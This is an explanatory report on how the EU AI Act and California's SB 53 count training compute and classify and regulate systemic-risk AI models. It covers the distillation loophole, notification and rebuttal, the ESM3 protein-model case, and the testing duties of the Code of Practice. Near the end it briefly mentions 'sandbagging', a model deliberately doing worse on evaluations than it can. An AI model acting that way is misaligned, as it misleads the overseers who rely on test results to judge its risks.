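The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Recital 111 extends this to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first run on a large body of data, and fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more specialised set. The European Commission turned the recital into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.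 Under SB 53, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

| Compute spent on | EU cumulative total | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
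| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Training models whose parameters go into a merged model | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models and other helper models | Left out | Not mentioned |
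| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Left out | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is data that a model generates for use in training. The Commission's example is a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Generating the samples can take more compute than training on the ones kept. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, whereas training on it takes six. If the same model generates the data and trains on it, and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on 10.

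Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and using a scoring method to reward its better attempts. The Commission's July 2025 annex doesn't name it, although developers were already using it heavily to train models to reason. Its compute still counts, because the general rule covers any compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. The compute used to generate the attempts should count too, since they are data that the model produces for its own training. The exception for reward models, which score the attempts, covers only the compute used to train them, so on a plain reading, the compute used to run them during reinforcement learning still counts.

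When a developer merges several models by combining their parameters, it adds up the compute that went into each. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, even though the merging itself takes almost no compute. If a developer starts training from an existing model's parameters instead of random ones, it also counts the compute that went into that model.

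To save memory, training software often discards the intermediate results of a forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission also excludes this repeated work from the count, so a provider that uses the hardware method has to subtract it to avoid overstating its total by up to a third.

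### The distillation loophole

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If the teacher's outputs are not public, the compute used to generate them apparently still counts, as synthetic data generation.

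Suppose a company trains a dense teacher model with 200 billion parameters using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a student model with 20 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^23. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. Including the teacher's training would bring the total to more than five times the threshold.

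*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the term "distillation loophole" for leaving the compute used to train a teacher model out of the student model's total. It argues that accounting rules that leave this loophole open may have very limited effect. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which was partly distilled from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 does not include the compute used to train R1. The paper praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the training compute of teacher models, but the final version left it out.

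The Commission may have closed part of the loophole elsewhere in the guidelines. It treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that blur a model's boundaries. A company's distilled version of its own systemic-risk model might therefore count as part of that model, regardless of the distilled model's separate compute total. But the annex excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that the distilled model has its own count. The guidelines don't reconcile the two passages. The loophole is clearest when the parent model belongs to another company.

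Casper and colleagues would count nearly all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including repeated computation and discarded branches of development. They think a narrow rule gives companies a reason to relabel work as research. They would make two main exceptions. The first is for resources that others have already released openly, because records of how they were made are often poor and anyone can use them. They suggest that regulators might still count what the developer itself released in the previous six months or so, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. The second exception is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission's rule counts this refusal training because it changes the parameters, so a provider just below the threshold has a small incentive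 to do less of it.

### Applying SB 53's rule

California's SB 53 counts later training toward its threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by dividing the work into stages. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and later adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. Successive updates to a model also add to its total. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. This makes little difference now because developers train large models almost entirely with floating-point numbers.

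The largest uncertainty is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on training and 3 × 10^25 on generating the data could argue that only the first figure belongs to the training run. The Attorney General could reply that the statute's list need not be complete because it begins with "shall include". Neither reading is obviously wrong, and California has no equivalent of the Commission's annex to settle the question.

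It's also not quite clear whether a company that builds on somebody else's model counts as a frontier developer. The rule for counting adds the original run to later modifications, so a small company that fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has a model above the threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The small company has used very little, so the better reading is that it isn't a frontier developer.

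### The 10^23 indicator

The EU also uses training compute to help determine whether a model first counts as general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, the sign of a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. About ten A100s running at full speed for a year would reach it.

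The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is based on a recital in the Act, which says that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and found that their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, records that the draft threshold was 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original example models were unrepresentative because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

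A dense model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, more than the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used, so models of that size will usually fall below the threshold. The indicator still covers many models. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more and 126 others that possibly were, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

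The indicator is not conclusive. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even with 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job, and the Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only play chess or forecast the weather. A model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify in exceptional cases if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. For this test, the provider counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters, so compute used to generate synthetic data is excluded. The count for the systemic-risk threshold is broader.

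### When someone modifies another company's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the further training significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the further training used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

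A third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens uses 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10, or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the original compute. It would have to train on more than 5.2 trillion tokens to become a provider. The number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out, and a company that modifies a dense model becomes a provider if its new training data is more than a third as large as the original data. The Commission chose a relative test so that it would treat modifiers of small and large models alike.

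A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute limit. This limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other models. Anyone modifying the 405-billion-parameter model without knowing its compute would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the limit that applies if the figure is known. An original provider that keeps the figure secret can therefore make the rule stricter for companies that modify its model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the information that providers keep for the authorities, but not among the information they must give to companies that build on their models.

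A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute normally has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the modified version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company takes on the systemic-risk duties. A modification could also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model. If a company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to an open model trained with 8 × 10^24, it has used more than a third of the original compute, and the cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold.

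California would treat that kind of company differently. If it uses 5 × 10^25 operations to further train another developer's open model, which was trained with 8 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU because it has used well over a third of the original model's training compute. In California, the combined total is 1.3 × 10^26, but the company itself has used only half the compute required to be a frontier developer, so on the better reading it has no duties under SB 53.

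The one-third rule applies only to parties other than the model's original provider. If the original provider trains the model further, the result counts as the same model, however much training is added. Another party may fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service without holding the parameters, and the Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

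The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. This threshold is very high. Casper and colleagues point out that modest further development can substantially alter what a highly capable model can do. A company could, for instance, use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The wider test of "significant change" might cover this, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but the Commission's FAQ describes the figure as though it were the whole test. California's unsuccessful 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead had a secondary threshold for further development of covered models.

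### Who checks the figures

Providers calculate their own figures. In the EU, a provider that notifies the Commission of a systemic-risk model reports its estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it calculated the number. It sends the documents through EU SEND, a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not send this notification, though the AI Office can ask for its technical documentation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026.

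California collects less information about training compute than the EU does. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but AGORA's copy of the statute does not list training compute among the report's contents. No state body routinely receives the compute figure on which the classification depends.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United Kingdom and the former US federal rules all relied on companies' own figures. None set up an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed all relevant training runs.

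Outsiders can't easily use the architecture method, because developers often keep the numbers of parameters and tokens secret. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, noted that of the companies then building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated its compute. They discuss several ways to verify declared figures, including protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large computing clusters, and comparing the results of the two estimation methods.

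A regulator could use cloud companies' billing records to check a developer's declared training compute. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, on the basis of its model's architecture, while its cloud bill shows 12 million hours on H100s. At 40% utilisation, those hours come to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer might have achieved only 21% utilisation, used half the hours for experiments, or reported a false number, and the regulator could ask it to explain the difference. Ansari rates this kind of check as deployable now, but it doesn't cover companies that own their data centres, and a developer can split its work among several cloud providers.

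The other techniques are less ready. Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power and network use has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing cluster but can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but they were designed for debugging and have little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough.

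The EU's total depends on what each operation was for, which even a perfectly accurate meter on the chips wouldn't record. Compute used to generate private training data counts, for example, but compute used for a failed experiment doesn't. A regulator therefore needs the developer's records as well as the meter. Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce an itemised account that an auditor can check, giving the purpose, calculation and reason for any exemption for each activity. The Commission already asks providers to document their assumptions and method, but neither EU law nor SB 53 requires an outside auditor to check the count.

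## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk in the EU

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it belongs in the class. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 sets out the procedure for both types of classification.

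These rules date from the original Act of 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed other parts of the Act. The European Commission's consolidated text of that date marks the Omnibus's additions and amendments, and shows none in Article 51.

### The first route: high-impact capabilities

The first route to classification requires no official decision. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider's extra duties start as soon as its model has high-impact capabilities.

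Article 51(1)(a) calls for an evaluation of a model's capabilities using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", and does not mention compute. The Commission is supposed to specify these tools in delegated acts, but it had adopted none when it issued the guidelines, so no benchmark score classified a model as posing systemic risk. Compute appears in Article 51(2), under which the law infers the capabilities from it.

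Read literally, Article 52(1) requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one that matched the best models with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. According to its FAQ, however, the Commission doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or carry out the safety duties unless it has designated the model. The first route is therefore a compute test for now. The only other trigger in the guidelines is the one-third rule for companies that modify a systemic-risk model.

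### Notification within two weeks

A provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification can therefore be due before training ends, and is usually due before it starts. Developers reserve their computers in advance, so the guidelines tell them to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pretraining run begins. They must notify if they can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold, even if they aren't certain.

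Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, in a run that starts on 15 March and lasts 100 days. At a steady pace, the model would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after 25 days, on 9 April. The company has to notify the Commission by 15 March, the day training begins, because the two weeks run from 1 March, when it knew the model would cross the threshold. If they ran from the crossing itself, the deadline would be 23 April.

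A model can also cross the threshold after release, for example if it was released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^24. The provider must then notify the Commission, even if customers have been using the model for a year.

According to the European Commission's general FAQ, the duty to notify applies to models that a provider intends to place on the EU market. The Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential for a product or service that the company sells to others in the EU, or if its use affects the rights of people there. A company that uses a model only for research has a stronger argument that the duty doesn't apply.

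If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The safety duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify doesn't postpone them.

### What a rebuttal must show

A provider can argue in its notification that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52(2), as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

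The guidelines allow two lines of argument. The more promising one is that the model doesn't match the most advanced models, so it lacks high-impact capabilities and the risks specific to them. The provider should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and techniques, the tools the model is likely to use, and how much text it can process at once.

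A developer can instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. It's hard to see what would persuade the Commission of this, because the guidelines rule out arguments based on safety measures and give no example of an argument that would work.

The provider has to produce the evidence, and the Commission asks whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. This test seems only slightly easier to meet than disproving the presumption, since "manifestly" suggests that a finely balanced case fails. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. If the leading models have used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 and got mediocre benchmark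 results has a decent case. A provider whose model used 2 × 10^26 would need to explain why so much computation produced so little capability.

The comparison with current leaders is hard to reconcile with the word "exceptionally". As the best models improve, more models will be above 10^25 FLOP but well behind the frontier, and each of their providers could make the same argument. If the Commission kept the current threshold and applied its test faithfully, successful rebuttals would become common.

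A more practical problem is that the arguments belong in the notification, which may be due before the model exists. A provider can then offer only forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from the results of a series of smaller models. Such forecasts can be wrong, particularly about abilities nobody thought to test. The FAQ does allow the Commission to consider evidence that arrives after the notification. The Commission can also account for uncertainty in its decision and set conditions for reassessing the model.

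### While the Commission decides

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments against classification, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Even a provider whose model poses no systemic risk therefore has to assess and reduce the model's risks until the Commission accepts its arguments.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and has a right to see the Commission's file. The final decision must include reasons. Rejection confirms that the model is classified as posing systemic risk and has been since it met the condition.

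Acceptance takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider. If the model in the earlier example crossed the threshold on 9 April and the Commission accepted the arguments on 1 October, the provider would have had the systemic-risk duties for nearly six months. Acceptance doesn't cancel those duties retroactively, so a breach in June would apparently still count.

A provider that has been granted an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then withdraw the exemption. It can also designate the same model later by the second route.

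### The second route: designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold. These can include widely used models that are less capable than the most advanced ones, because Article 51(1)(b) requires only "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models with high-impact capabilities.

When the Commission designates a model based on equivalent capabilities or impact, it changes the model's status, so the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. A model whose provider failed to notify was already in the systemic-risk class, and designating it only makes this official.

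| How the model enters the class | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notification |
| Designation after a failure to notify | When the model met the condition | No specific procedure |
| Designation for equivalent capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |

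The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve two-year terms, and none may have a conflict of interest with a provider. The model rules began to apply in August 2025, so for ten months nobody could issue a qualified alert.

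An alert requires a simple majority of the panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The rule on designation in Article 52(4) refers only to alerts of the first kind, but this makes little difference because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after reading either kind.

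The panel cannot designate a model itself, and the Commission isn't obliged to follow an alert. The Commission "may" use its powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board. Outside experts may also find it hard to gather evidence for an alert, because the provider holds much of it. A third of the members, 20 people in a full panel, can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office can refuse.

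### The Annex XIII criteria

When the Commission considers whether a model is equivalent, it must take into account seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces:

- (a) The number of parameters.
- (b) The quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens.
- (c) Training compute. The Commission can also use other signs of it, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training, which helps if it doesn't have a reliable FLOP figure.
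- (d) The kinds of input and output, such as text or images, and the state of the art for each kind. The annex mentions biological sequences as an example.
- (e) Benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. These include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. The Commission's FAQ notes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for the models behind AI agents.
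- (f) Whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The annex presumes this if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
- (g) The number of registered end-users, with no figure attached.

Reaching 10,000 registered business users only creates a presumption about criterion (f). The Commission still has to assess the model as a whole, so the figure is not a second threshold like 10^25 FLOP. If 12,000 European firms had registered to use a modest model for drafting invoices, the Commission would presume that the model had a high impact through its reach, but it could reasonably find that nothing else about the model justified designation.

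Counting registered users also works poorly for open models, because a firm that downloads a model's parameters from a public website may never register with the provider. An open model could run inside 50,000 European businesses without reaching the threshold, while a smaller competitor that sells access through customer accounts reaches it easily.

The annex doesn't weight the criteria or require a model to meet a minimum number of them. The first three mostly measure the size of the effort behind a model, so a model that became dangerous through a new method would score low on them and high on criterion (e). The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated experts to develop practical methods for deciding when models might pose systemic risks. Their work informed the guidelines, which still don't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.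 The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act.

### Leaving the class

Once the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision", so the provider can't just repeat its original case. It could cite new evaluations, a sharp fall in users, or the release of much better models. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

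The reassessment procedure covers only these designated models. There is no equivalent for a model that was classified through the compute presumption and then fell behind the frontier, because its provider was supposed to contest the classification in the notification. The Commission can include conditions for later review in its decision, which may help a provider that did contest it. Article 52 offers nothing comparable to a provider that accepted the classification and later wants it removed.

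### A hard case: ESM3

Annex XIII refers to biological sequences, which raises the question of whether the systemic-risk class can include models that work with biology rather than ordinary language. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine a family of models from EvolutionaryScale in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They think EvolutionaryScale should have the systemic-risk duties, but conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

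ESM3 works with a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape, and its function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest. For instance, a researcher can enter part of a chain and some keywords for the desired function, and ESM3 proposes a complete protein. The model comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but the other two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

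The same abilities might help someone design a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can combine into a large one. If each of seven independent steps had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising four of them to 75% would bring that to about 4%, a fivefold increase. But if the materials or a laboratory were nearly impossible to get, an attack would remain very unlikely to succeed even after a fivefold increase. The paper also acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and cites other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk.

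#### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so the first question is whether ESM3 is one. ESM3 can clearly be built into many products, as the definition requires. It's much less clear that it "displays significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

The best argument for classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model comes from the billion-parameter rule in Recital 98, on which the Commission based its 10^23 FLOP indicator. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 can also perform several different tasks, including predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, proposing a sequence for a given structure, and labelling a protein's function.

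The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Their indicator requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, on the grounds that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Qureshi and colleagues reasonably take this to mean human language. ESM3 users can enter function keywords, but the model outputs proteins. The guidelines also exclude narrow models of weather and of "physical systems".

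The training compute that the paper gives for the smallest model, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, almost certainly belongs to the largest one. That figure is ten times the indicator for general-purpose models. By the usual formula, training 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens that the paper reports takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP per pass through the data, so the smallest model would need about 165 passes to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 98 billion parameters would need between two and three. The smallest model, which is the downloadable one and worries Qureshi and colleagues most, is therefore probably well below the indicator.

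None of this is conclusive, because the guidelines accept that a model can, in exceptional cases, be general-purpose without meeting the indicator. The dispute is about whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough to make a model general-purpose. If it is, a chess program that picks moves, evaluates positions and composes puzzles might qualify too. Protein design has far more uses than chess, in medicine and industry for example, but they all rely on the same specialised knowledge. The better reading of the current guidelines is that ESM3 isn't general-purpose, though the Act leaves room for the Commission to change its position or for the Court of Justice to disagree.

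Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences doesn't settle the question either. It shows that lawmakers considered such data, but it would still serve a purpose even if it covered only general-purpose language models that can also read and write protein or DNA sequences.

ESM3's provider might have another defence, because the Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The downloadable version is free for research, which supports this defence, but the family's licences also permit some commercial use.

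#### Does it meet the criteria?

If the Commission decided that ESM3 was general-purpose after all, the model would look modest on criteria (a) to (c). Its largest version has about a quarter as many parameters as the 405-billion-parameter language model in the earlier compute example, and was trained with about a tenth of the compute needed for the presumption. Nothing in the paper shows that ESM3 has 10,000 business users in the EU or a large number of end-users, so criteria (f) and (g) don't support classifying it as posing systemic risk.

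The case for designating ESM3 rests on criteria (d) and (e). ESM3 handles biological sequences, and Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents it as a frontier model for protein design. Whether this is enough depends on which abilities are compared. ESM3 is far less capable than the most advanced general-purpose models overall, but it might match or exceed them on proteins. Criterion (d) supports the narrower comparison, because it refers to thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input and output. Designation would then be defensible, though the Commission would want better evidence of danger than a subjective rating of seven steps.

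Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with new guidelines that drop or loosen the language requirement. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could revise them without new legislation. A more thorough solution would be to amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Any of these measures would come too late to control the ESM3 parameters people have already downloaded, but could still affect ESM3's successors.

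### Designations, rebuttals and the list so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published a list, designated any model or accepted any rebuttal. Its two sets of FAQs and its page for filing notifications mention none of these. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission note on what would change in August 2026, describes information the AI Office has received from providers and its technical discussions with them, but names no models.

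Models above the threshold enter the class automatically, so it can include models even though the Commission has designated none. According to the same note, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice. Outsiders can't tell how many providers have tried to rebut the classification, because notifications are confidential and Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on them.

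The Act sets no date for the first list. It also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and a list of every notified model could include some still in training, revealing a company's plans months before release. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out models already on sale.

The missing list also affects companies that modify a model without knowing how much compute was used to train the original. Such a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more compute than a substitute limit, which is a hundred times higher if the original is a systemic-risk model. A company that uses 10^24 FLOP, for example, becomes a provider if the original is an ordinary model but not if it is a systemic-risk model. Without a list, the company may have to ask the original provider which limit applies.

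## What the EU requires of providers of systemic-risk models

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document the model and disclose some facts about it. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also assess what serious harm the model could cause, reduce that risk, and protect the model from theft.

Article 53 of the Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, gives every provider four duties. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright holders' objections to the use of their work. It must publish a summary of its training content using the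 AI Office's template. Under Recital 108, the AI Office checks whether the provider has met the two copyright-related duties, but doesn't review the training data work by work.

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and it must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it.

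| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
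| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### What an open-source model loses

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. A provider that charges for the model, or makes money from it through technical support, does not qualify under Recital 103. Providers that qualify must still meet the copyright duties, because publishing the parameters reveals little about the training data.

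A model classified as systemic-risk loses all three exemptions. Suppose an American company has published an open model and later publishes a further-trained version whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Unless it can rebut the classification, the company must write the technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU. The representative verifies that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and must resign if it has reason to think that the company is breaking the rules. The company also takes on the four duties in Article 55.

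Some of those duties are poorly suited to open models. A provider can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it may learn about an incident only from the news. The cybersecurity duty becomes easier to meet, because there is no point in guarding parameters that anyone can download.

### The framework

Article 55 doesn't specify any test a model must pass or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter provides much of the detail in ten commitments. According to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an explainer from the European think tank interface, over 1,000 participants contributed to the whole Code through workshops and written comments.

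The earlier example helps explain the chapter. The company notifies the Commission on 15 March, the day its 100-day training run starts. Suppose it has signed the Code and plans to release the model on 1 September.

The company must first write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and control systemic risks. According to the chapter as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so by 12 April, and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

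The framework sets the levels of risk the company will accept and the safeguards it will need at each level. It must also include a forecast of when the company expects to have a model that ranks as more dangerous on the company's own scale than any it has now. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. After release, the company reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something goes wrong. The review must record any times the company broke its own rules, and why.

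While the model is training, the company runs quick tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, for example after each quarter of the planned compute. A worrying result can lead it to carry out the full risk assessment early. Otherwise it must complete that assessment before release.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

After listing the possible systemic risks and writing its scenarios, the company gathers general evidence on each risk from sources such as incident databases, research papers and expert interviews. It uses this evidence to design tests of the model.

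The chapter requires the testers to make the model perform as well as a relevant attacker could, if necessary by giving it tools or training it further. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards so that they don't mistake a refusal to answer for an inability to answer. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The example company finishes training on 23 June, so it has ten weeks before release and should expect testing to take at least four of them.

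The company uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. It can express the estimate as a percentage and a sum in euros, or as a label such as "moderate".

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the company can use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

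A simple set of tiers for biological weapons might look like this:

1. The model explains what is already in textbooks.
2. The model helps a trained biologist to find out why a dangerous experiment failed.
3. The model guides someone with no training through the whole process.

The company has to add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. If the new model scores just below tier 2, and users got the company's last model to perform better than the tests had predicted, the company might reasonably apply the tier 2 safeguards.

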